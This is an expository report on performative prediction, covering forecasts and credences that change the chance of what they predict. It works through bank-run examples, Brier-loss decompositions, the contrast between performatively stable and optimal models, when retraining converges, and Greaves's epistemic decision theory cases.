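# Performative Prediction and Credences That Affect Their Own Accuracy

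## Predictions and beliefs that affect their own accuracy

A performative prediction is one that changes the chance of the event it is about. Forecasts of natural events mostly do not do this. An astronomer's prediction of a comet's return, for example, has no effect on the comet. Forecasts about people can affect what happens because people read them and act on them. An unpublished belief can have the same effect if holding it changes how the believer behaves or feels. Economists and sociologists have written about such cases since the 1920s, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers have more recently built formal theories of them. All these cases raise the same difficulty, which is that people judge forecasts and beliefs by their accuracy, but here the accuracy depends partly on which forecast or belief one adopts.

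*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers look at the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so a high figure makes a run more likely and a low one makes it less likely. The newspaper could print a figure that matches the probability it produces, such as 60% if the chance of a run is 60% once readers have seen that figure. Or it could print the figure with the smallest average error after readers have reacted. These two figures can be far apart, whereas they are the same for a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather.

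### How a forecast changes the chance

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a run on the fictional Last National Bank, which was sound and flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queue frightened other depositors, and by the end of the next day the rumour was true. Merton also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give an everyday example of this, in which a navigation system recommends the fastest road away from a concert, most drivers take it, and it is no longer the fastest.

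Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on how people respond to what they expect of others. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a panic are trackers, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. If the forecast shapes what people expect, trackers push the outcome towards the forecast and hermits push it away.

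Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at the outset and becomes true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, finds this too narrow, because sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to get wrong. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to know whether to describe the crowd as peaceable to begin with. Biggs therefore relies on the counterfactual that the crowd would have dispersed if the police had believed otherwise and held back. Counterfactuals are also useful for probabilities, because the chance of a run on the bank is not well defined until one specifies what the depositors have read.

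The event therefore has a chance for each possible forecast. The *response function* f gives the chance f(x) of the event once the forecaster has adopted the forecast x, a number from 0 to 1. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat, since the chance is the same whatever the forecaster announces. For the bank it slopes upwards, and for the recommended road, where x is the forecast chance of a jam, it slopes downwards. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a fixed point of f, if f(x) = x, meaning that it equals the chance that results from making it. For a self-fulfilling prophecy, Biggs also requires that some of the people involved misunderstand what caused the outcome, as when depositors fail to see that their own withdrawals broke the bank. Self-consistency doesn't require any such misunderstanding. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster who knows f, and the hard questions arise for exactly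 this kind of forecaster.

The same notation covers private beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) defines a person's *credence* in a proposition as the strength of their belief in it, on a scale from 0 (least) to 1 (most). In Merton's example, an anxious student who is convinced of failing spends more time worrying than studying, and does badly. In one of Biggs's examples, the placebo response, a patient's belief that they have received a painkiller relieves the pain. In both examples, x is a credence rather than a published number, and f(x) is the chance of failing, or of relief, for someone who holds that credence.

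### Two parts of the expected error

This report compares forecasts by their *Brier loss*, a measure of error that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower loss is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has a loss of 0.09 if the day stays dry and 0.49 if it rains.

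The Brier loss is a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. Some other losses lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the chance of rain is p, the expected difference for a report of x is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. With p = 0.3 this equals 0.3 + 0.4x, which is smallest at x = 0, so a forecaster who thinks rain is 30% likely would do best to report that it will certainly stay dry.

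Squaring removes this incentive. If the event has a fixed chance p, the expected Brier loss of a report x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= p − 2px + x²

= p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the *unpredictability* of the event, the loss that remains even for someone who knows the chance exactly. It is zero when the event is certain or impossible, and greatest, at 0.25, for a fair coin. The term (x − p)² is the *miscalibration* of the report, the squared distance between the report and the chance. (Forecasters also call a long series of forecasts "calibrated" when, for instance, it rains on 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Here the word applies to a single forecast and a single chance.) When p is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the miscalibration, which is zero exactly when x = p, so reporting the chance honestly is the unique best policy.

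Now let the chance depend on the report, so that f(x) stands where p stood:

expected loss = f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (x − f(x))².

The forecaster now has some control over both terms. They can bring the report closer to the chance, and they can also choose a report that makes the event more predictable by pushing its chance towards 0 or 1. Making the event more predictable may be worth some miscalibration.

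A forecast of a bank run can make the run much more likely. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% when the forecast is zero and rises five points for every ten points added to the forecast. A forecast of x then leads to a run with probability f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x.

| Forecast x | Chance of a run f(x) | Unpredictability | Miscalibration | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
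| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, but the newspaper's expected loss falls steadily as its forecast rises, so it minimizes that loss by announcing that a run is certain. This announcement raises the chance of a run from 60% to 80%, still twenty points below the forecast. For a sounder bank, with f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x, the self-consistent forecast is 20%, with an expected loss of 0.16, but a forecast of zero has the lowest expected loss, 0.10. That forecast is too low, because the chance of a run is then 10%, half what it would be under the self-consistent forecast.

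Oesterheld and colleagues prefer self-consistent forecasts because readers can use them. If a printed 100% can mean a chance of 80%, and there is no limit on the gap between the printed figure and the actual chance, a reader can conclude nothing from the figure. But the forecast with the smaller loss is more accurate by the agreed measure. Over many such banks, a newspaper that always printed 60% would have a worse record than one that always printed 100%. And 60% is the true chance only because the newspaper printed it.

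### Whether a published forecast can come true

Early writers on the subject worried that a published forecast might never be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed what was being forecast.

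Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps to himself and which therefore don't affect the outcome. In their example, suppliers of a commodity base their price expectations partly on the published forecast, and those expectations affect the price, so the actual price is a function of the forecast. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). The question in both papers was whether some forecast exists that comes true after everyone has read it and reacted.

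They answered that it does, so long as the variables are bounded and the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The general proof uses L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single number between 0 and 1 school calculus is enough. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 at x = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 at some x from 0 to 1, and there f(x) = x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's version as a drawing exercise. Nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal.

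The result can fail without continuity. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. There are few cases if it gives the order and many if it doesn't. A forecast above one half therefore makes the chance of many cases 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is self-consistent. A forecast of exactly one half still has the smallest possible Brier loss, 0.25, but it describes the outcome poorly, because many cases are certain given that forecast.

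A single official with a sharp cut-off makes f jump, but f is much smoother when it reflects the responses of a large population whose members have slightly different cut-offs. Oesterheld and colleagues note that f can include anything else the forecaster is unsure about by averaging over it, and a forecaster who does not know exactly where the government's cut-off lies will then typically have a continuous f. Continuity therefore seems a mild assumption for most forecasts addressed to the public, but a doubtful one where a known rule triggers a decision.

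Other limits of the 1954 result are more troublesome in practice. It guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no method for finding one. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers believe the forecast, and might never learn it. There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. A bank may have one at 10% and another at 90%, for example, though Oesterheld and colleagues note that there can be only one if a change in the forecast always changes the response by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class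 of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a good answer to the search problem. It proves that a forecaster who can observe how outcomes respond can efficiently find forecasts that match them, even if the response jumps. The forecaster may have to randomise. In the Covid case, one could toss a coin each time and publish a figure just below or just above one half; cases would then be high about half the time, in line with the average forecast. But coming true is a weak test of a forecast, because forecasts can, as Perdomo also shows, match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation in them, while other forecasts would have had much smaller errors.

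Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had little reason to notice that a forecast can fit the world it produces without having the smallest possible error. They forecast a price or a vote share, which the model fixed exactly once the forecast was out. A forecast that matched the outcome had zero error, so no other forecast could do better. In terms of the Brier loss, there was no unpredictability left to reduce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner likewise explain that a forecast that fits the world it produces may not be the most accurate one when perfect prediction is out of reach.

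### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

The theory of scoring rules developed alongside this work but excluded the problem by assumption. In his 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Boeken and colleagues, who quote the line, observe that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. The proof that honesty is best depends on it, since the derivation above shows that the proof fails when p is replaced by f(x).

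Philosophers began to drop the assumption that beliefs don't affect the facts they are about in 2013, when Hilary Greaves published cases in which a person's credence does change those facts. They started from epistemic decision theory, which applies the theory of rational choice to belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory replaces possible actions with possible states of belief, and ordinary utility with a measure of purely epistemic value, such as accuracy. Philosophers typically compare two sets of credences in each possible state of the world and reject one if the other is better in every state. This comparison is much less natural if the choice of credence affects which state is actual.

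Machine-learning researchers separately dropped the assumption that a prediction doesn't affect what it predicts, starting in 2020, when Perdomo and three colleagues set out a theory of models whose deployment changes the data they have to predict. The theory has two formal notions of a good model, which correspond to the two answers to the newspaper's question. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that result from deploying it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when every model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

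## Stable and optimal predictors

A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults changes the data it will later use for training. If the model rates a customer as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Customers may also learn which facts about them improve their ratings, and change those facts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example to introduce their theory of performative prediction, which extends the newspaper's problem from one forecast to models that make many.

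### The distribution map and the two definitions

A model turns facts about a case, such as a customer's income and number of credit lines, into a forecast. Its forecasts depend on a list of numbers called parameters, written θ (theta), and training means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss on a dataset. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, so that each combination of facts and outcomes has a fixed probability. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map* D, where D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The response function f describes the simplest case, in which the model is a single forecast x and the event happens with probability f(x) under D(x). Because D depends only on θ, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution.

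Write ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a case Z, and E for the expected value. The *decoupled risk* is the expected loss of one model, θ′, on the data that another model's deployment produces:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ).

The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

A model θ is *performatively stable* if, for every model θ′,

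DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′).

It is *performatively optimal* if, for every model θ′,

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′).

The two definitions differ only in the data used to judge rival models. A model θ is stable if no other model fits the data from θ's deployment better, and optimal if no other model would do better on the data from its own deployment than θ does on θ's. A stable model therefore needs no retraining, because fitting a new model to the data it produces gives the same model back. Some other model may fit an optimal model's data better, so keeping the optimal model may mean repeatedly choosing not to retrain.

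Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a deployer can check that a model is stable by deploying it once and retraining on the resulting data, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce if deployed. In game theory, a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and takes the other's reaction into account.

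### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and on the forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The chance of heads is then

½ + μX + εθX,

where μ (mu) measures how much the feature matters and ε (epsilon) how strongly the forecast moves the coin. Under the Brier loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two agree only if ε = 0.

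When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25 and the optimal model has θ = 1/3. For tosses with X = +1 (the case X = −1 is the mirror image), the stable model forecasts 0.75, which is the chance of heads when it is deployed. The optimal model forecasts 0.833, but the chance of heads when it is deployed is only 0.767. The table gives the expected loss of each forecast on the data from each deployment.

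| Deployed forecast | Chance of heads | Loss of forecasting 0.75 | Loss of forecasting 0.833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

In both rows 0.75 has the lower loss, so anyone who compares the two forecasts on the same data will prefer 0.75, whichever one the deployer announced. But a deployer who announces 0.75 gets a loss of 0.1875, while one who announces 0.833 gets 0.1833, because the more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable and this outweighs its miscalibration.

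Suppose the deployer of the optimal model sees that 76.7% of the tosses landed heads and corrects the forecast to 0.767. The chance of heads then falls to 0.753 and the loss rises to 0.186, so a standard statistical correction has made the predictor less accurate.

### Any linear response

The same calculation works for any event whose chance is a linear function of the forecast, f(x) = a + bx. The *slope* b is the number of points by which the chance rises when the forecast rises by one point. (The coin with X = +1 has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2.) The self-consistent forecast solves x = a + bx, so it is

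x = a/(1 − b).

For a single forecast, self-consistent and performatively stable mean the same thing under the Brier loss, because the best forecast for fixed data is the chance itself. To find the optimal forecast, put a + bx into the expected Brier loss and collect terms:

expected loss = a + (b − 2a)x + (1 − 2b)x².

If b is below ½, this curve is a bowl, and its lowest point is at

x = (a − b/2)/(1 − 2b).

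If the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1, the optimal forecast is 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If b is above ½, the loss curve bends downward, so the lowest loss is at 0 or 1. The loss is a for a forecast of 0 and 1 − a − b for a forecast of 1. The two banks described earlier have b = ½, which makes the squared term vanish, so the newspaper's loss changed along a straight line and the best forecast was at one end of the range.

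For b below ½, the two formulas have a simple relation:

optimal − ½ = (stable − ½) × (1 − b)/(1 − 2b).

When forecasts are self-fulfilling (b positive), the multiplier is greater than 1, so the optimal forecast is more extreme than the stable one. For the coin, the multiplier is 4/3, so the stable forecast is 0.25 away from one half and the optimal forecast is 0.333 away. When forecasts are self-defeating (b negative), the multiplier is less than 1, and the optimal forecast is closer to one half than the stable one. For example, if the chance of a jam on the recommended road is 0.9 − 0.5x, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 0.575. The slightly lower forecast draws in more drivers and makes a jam slightly more likely, which reduces the loss only from 0.24 to 0.239.

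Stable and optimal forecasts differ here because a yes-or-no event becomes more or less predictable whenever its chance moves. A quantity can change without becoming more or less predictable. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts the duration of a trip from the weather, where a prediction of a slow trip keeps some drivers away. Suppose that the trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day, that rain adds 12, and that each minute the prediction rises above 30 takes half a minute off the trip. The stable model predicts 38 minutes in the rain, and the trip takes 38 minutes. Its error is zero, so it is also optimal. It would still be optimal if the trip time also varied at random by an amount that the prediction didn't affect, since the deployer could not reduce that part of the loss.

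### When retraining settles down

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, deploy it, collect the data that follow, and fit again. In the coin example, a deployer who first forecasts 0.7 sees heads 74% of the time, then forecasts 0.74 and sees heads 74.8% of the time. The forecasts approach the stable forecast of 0.75, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of five each round.

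Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining behaves like this in general, under three assumptions. One concerns the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. The map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by any distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. The distribution's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For a single yes-or-no event with a linear response, ε is the absolute value of the slope b.

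The other assumptions are that the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth. Strong convexity means that the loss, as a function of the parameters, curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. Smoothness means that its gradient, or slope with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

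The proof bounds how much the model can change in one round of retraining. If the deployer moves the model by a distance d, the data move by at most εd, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most βεd. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than 1, the steps shrink geometrically, and the models converge to one that retraining does not change.

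The Brier loss has β = γ, so the condition for a single event is that the slope of f stays strictly between −1 and 1. Because f(x) is a probability, the only linear functions that violate this condition are f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x. With f(x) = 1 − x, the stable forecast is 0.5, but a deployer who starts at 0.2 sees the event 80% of the time, switches to 0.8, sees it 20% of the time, and keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8.

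When outcomes respond abruptly to forecasts, there may be no self-consistent forecast. One case in the 2020 paper works this way, like the social-distancing order, and retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameter instead of bowl-shaped, the best model for any data is at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump between −1 and 1 however weakly the model affects the data.

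"Performative Prediction" tests the theory in a simulation of credit scoring, using records of 18,357 people from a public dataset. Applicants changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. It converged in more than one setting, although only one met the condition ε < γ/β, so retraining can also work where the theorem gives no guarantee. The researchers wrote the formula for how applicants reacted, so the simulation doesn't show how sensitive real applicants are.

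### How far apart the two models can be

The deployer usually wants a low loss, and retraining at best finds a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues therefore bound the distance between the two. Suppose that the loss is γ-strongly convex, that the map is ε-sensitive, and that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data. Then any stable model and any optimal model are within

2Lε/γ

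of each other. This theorem doesn't need smoothness, and it holds even if there are several stable models.

The proof compares the stable and optimal models, which are a distance d apart. On the stable model's data, strong convexity implies that the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. The optimal model's loss on its own data can be lower by at most Lεd, because the two data distributions are at most εd apart. That loss must be no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data, or the optimal model would not be optimal. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by d gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

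For one forecast of one event, L = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound equals ε. The coin has ε = 0.2, and its stable and optimal forecasts are 0.083 apart. When ε is small, the theorem guarantees that the two forecasts are close. But when ε = 0.7, the bound rules out few forecasts, and none if the stable forecast is near 0.5.

### Retraining towards the worst model

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges to a stable model, but that model has the highest performative risk of any model. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Allowing a wider range of parameters can make the gap between the stable and optimal models arbitrarily large.

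For a single event under the Brier loss, that range corresponds to slopes between ½ and 1. Take f(x) = 0.15 + 0.7x. The expected loss is 0.15 + 0.4x − 0.4x², which is a hill with its top at x = 0.5. The forecast 0.5 is also the only self-consistent one. It has a loss of 0.25, the same as a fair coin, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a loss of 0.15. A forecaster who starts at 1 and retrains goes through these rounds:

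| Forecast | Chance that results | Loss of this forecast | Loss of the retrained forecast on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
| 0.745 | 0.672 | 0.226 | 0.221 |
| 0.672 | 0.620 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last column shows what the forecaster expects to gain. Based on the data from the first round, lowering the forecast to 0.85 should cut the loss from 0.150 to 0.128. But lowering the forecast also lowers the chance of the event, and the loss rises to 0.201. The same thing happens in every round, and the forecaster ends up perfectly calibrated about an event that has become as unpredictable as possible. Retraining can therefore raise the loss in every round, which matters to anyone who uses the loss to measure progress.

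Stability can also be uninformative because too many models are stable. If f(x) = x, every forecast is self-consistent, and retraining never changes the initial forecast. The loss then depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is, so forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal. Miller and colleagues give a similar case of predicting a quantity, in which every model is stable but only one is optimal. They compare it to a prediction of failure that discourages a student, much as in Merton's example.

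The same paper also gives conditions under which the performative risk is convex. In that case, a deployer could find the optimal model by trying models and moving towards lower losses. The result assumes strong convexity, smoothness and a condition called mixture dominance. This condition compares the data produced by a model halfway between two others with an equal mix of the data those two would produce. It requires that no model have a higher expected loss on the former than on the latter, and likewise for other proportions. Linear responses to forecasts of a yes-or-no event always satisfy it. Under these assumptions, the performative risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the threshold for retraining. For the Brier loss this is a slope of ½, the value at which the performative risk above changed from convex to concave.

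For some quantities, the performative risk is convex however strongly the prediction affects them. In one of their examples, the predicted quantity has mean m whatever the prediction, but its standard deviation is ε times the prediction. The only stable prediction is m, and the optimal one is m/(1 + ε²). With ε = 1, the optimal prediction is half the true mean, because a lower prediction makes the quantity less variable. Retraining never reaches this optimum, because the best fit to any batch of data is m.

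### What later theory has added

Some later work makes the convergence theorem more practical. Finding the exact best model in each round takes a lot of data, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied deployers who see one case at a time and adjust the parameters slightly after each. They proved that this method also converges to the stable model if ε < γ/β, and that gradient descent can fail to converge above that threshold even with unlimited data. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier convergence results relied on the sensitivity condition.

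Kehrenberg and colleagues list several extensions. When the environment reacts gradually, so that today's data depend on yesterday's as well as on the model, similar theorems hold, but the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). When the loss is not convex, researchers have proved convergence only to models that small adjustments would barely improve. Other results state their assumptions in terms of a model's outputs instead of its parameters, and neural networks can satisfy these assumptions much more easily.

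Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that above the threshold, computing even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. The difficulty begins just above the threshold and persists when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. So the existence result from 1954 doesn't help much in practice if the model has many parameters. A single stable forecast is easy to find by repeatedly halving the interval, checking each time whether the chance is above or below the forecast. Perdomo's search method avoids the difficulty because it allows randomised forecasts and only has to meet a weaker requirement than finding a fixed stable model.

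Another line of work adds a penalty for large parameters or predictions to the training objective. This *regularisation* makes the loss more strongly curved, which helps retraining converge. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that plain retraining can be suboptimal even for simple shifts in the data, that small samples make this worse, and that regularisation can correct both problems. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) studies how to scale the penalty in linear regression. An advantage of regularisation is that the deployer doesn't need an exact estimate of how deployment will change the data.

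In the coin example, with a penalty of δθ² added to the Brier loss, retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 + δ − ε), which equals the optimal μ/(1 − 2ε) when δ = −ε. The right penalty is therefore positive for self-defeating forecasts, where ε is negative. For self-fulfilling forecasts it is negative, which rewards extreme forecasts, and a positive penalty moves the model away from the optimum. A deployer therefore needs to know at least the direction of the effect to choose a penalty.

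*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt 2026) studies what retraining does when the feedback is strong. In its main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The expected watch time is s + bh, where s depends on the quality of the video and h is the prediction. Plain retraining converges only if b is between −1 and 1, and at b = 1 there is no stable model. With a large enough penalty on the predictions, retraining converges for any positive b, and the predictions it reaches are proportional to s. The platform can therefore rank its videos by quality even if its own influence on watch time is much larger than that of quality. However, the predictions are not correct watch times, because the penalty shrinks them all.

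Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. In this linear setting, with no penalty, each change in the model is b times the previous change, so three successive models are enough to calculate b. In the coin example, the forecasts 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748 differ by 0.04 and then by 0.008, so b = 0.2. The constant part of the response is 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.6, and the stable forecast is 0.6/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. Hardt uses the method to find the stable model, but b and the constant also give the optimal forecast, 0.833. The method assumes that the response stays the same from round to round. Hardt notes that if the environment drifts for other reasons, the ratio between successive changes no longer measures only the model's effect.

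## Thought experiments in which a credence changes the facts

A deployer who keeps a performatively optimal model may be keeping forecasts that the data contradict. In "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked whether it could likewise be rational to adopt a false belief that would make one's other beliefs more accurate. In three of her five short cases, a credence changes the chance of an event. In the other two, the credence is only evidence about something that has already happened.

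### Credences that change the chances

In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she thinks, so her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it. The only self-consistent credence is ½. It is also the most accurate, because her expected Brier loss, 1 − 3x + 3x², is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 0.25.

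In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and if he jumps with credence x that he will succeed, his confidence makes his chance of success x. Because the response is f(x) = x, every credence is self-consistent, but the expected loss, x(1 − x), falls from 0.25 at a credence of ½ to zero at credences of 0 and 1. Bob is therefore perfectly accurate if he is certain that he will land safely or certain that he will fall.

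*Imps* involves several credences at once. Emily is in a garden and can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5y. If Emily is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and the best credence she can have that any one of them will come out is ½. But if she could convince herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten would certainly come out, and she could be certain that they would. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe", since Emily gets ten perfectly accurate beliefs in return for one that is obviously false.

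Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out what the bribe is worth. Suppose that Emily gives credence y to the visible child and 1 − 0.5y, the true chance, to each of the others. Her total expected loss is

(1 − y)² + 10 × (1 − 0.5y) × 0.5y = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

The first term is Emily's error about the visible child, and the second is the unpredictability of the other ten. The total rises from 1 at y = 0 to 2.5 at y = 1, so the more confident Emily is that the visible child is there, the less accurate she is overall. Yet the only credences that match the facts they produce are those with y = 1.

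| Case | Self-consistent credences | Expected loss | Most accurate credences | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ½ | 0.25 | ½ | 0.25 |
| Leap | any x | x(1 − x) | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Imps | visible child 1, others ½ | 2.5 | visible child 0, others 1 | 1 |

The result depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With n children there, the total loss is 1 + (n − 4) × y(2 − y)/4. If n is four, the loss is 1 whatever the value of y. If n is less than four, believing what she sees gives the lowest loss. Disbelieving it lowers the loss only if there are at least five children.

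It also depends on the measure of accuracy, as Konek and Levinstein note, although they add that one can construct a similar bribe for any measure. The logarithmic loss, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to whatever turns out to be true. It is infinite for someone who gives a truth no credence, so Emily's best credence in the visible child is above zero, but it is still only about 0.06. Her loss is then about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she is certain that the child is there.

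### Credences that are evidence about the facts

In *Embezzlement*, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague had an opportunity to scramble some files by tossing a fair coin for each claim in them and replacing the claim with its negation if the coin landed heads. The chance that he did so equals his prediction of Charlie's credence in his guilt, and he is very good at predicting what Charlie thinks. Charlie has now read the files and must settle on a credence in the colleague's guilt and in each claim. Each claim is certainly true if the files are intact, and has a 50% chance of being true if the colleague scrambled them. Charlie's beliefs can't alter the files now, but if Charlie believes that the colleague is innocent, the colleague probably predicted this and left the files alone.

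In *Arrogance*, Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. Arrogant people tend not to think that they are, so the less Dean suspects he is arrogant, the more likely he is to be. His opinion is a symptom of the trait but doesn't affect it. Suppose that people with credence x in their own arrogance are arrogant with probability 1 − x, as in *Promotion*.

These cases have no response function in the sense used so far, because adopting the credence doesn't cause anything. They are modelled on problems that divide decision theorists. Embezzlement resembles Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he expected you to take it alone. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal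 decision theorists take both, because the choice can't affect what is in the boxes. Greaves adapts both theories to belief.

She states them in terms of expected accuracy, which a rational person should maximize. In terms of losses, the *evidential* version is to choose the set of credences c with the lowest value of

Σ Cr(S | c) × L(c, S).

The sum runs over the possible states of the world S. L(c, S) is the total Brier loss of the credences c in state S, and Cr(S | c) is the person's current credence in S on the supposition that they adopt c. The *causal* version is to minimize

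Σ Cr(K) × L(c, K),

where each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the facts depend on what the person does. The weights don't depend on c here, so the evidence that a credence provides about the world has no influence on the choice. Its effects do count, because they are part of K.

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* shows how the causal formula works in a case like Leap, where your chance of doing a handstand equals your credence that you will manage it. Suppose the only credences available are 0, ½ and 1. You are certain to succeed with a credence of 1 and certain to fail with a credence of 0, so the dependency hypotheses can differ only about whether you would succeed with a credence of ½. Whichever hypothesis is right, a credence of ½ has a loss of 0.25 and credences of 0 and 1 have no loss, so the causal theorist can rule out ½ without knowing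 how probable each hypothesis is.

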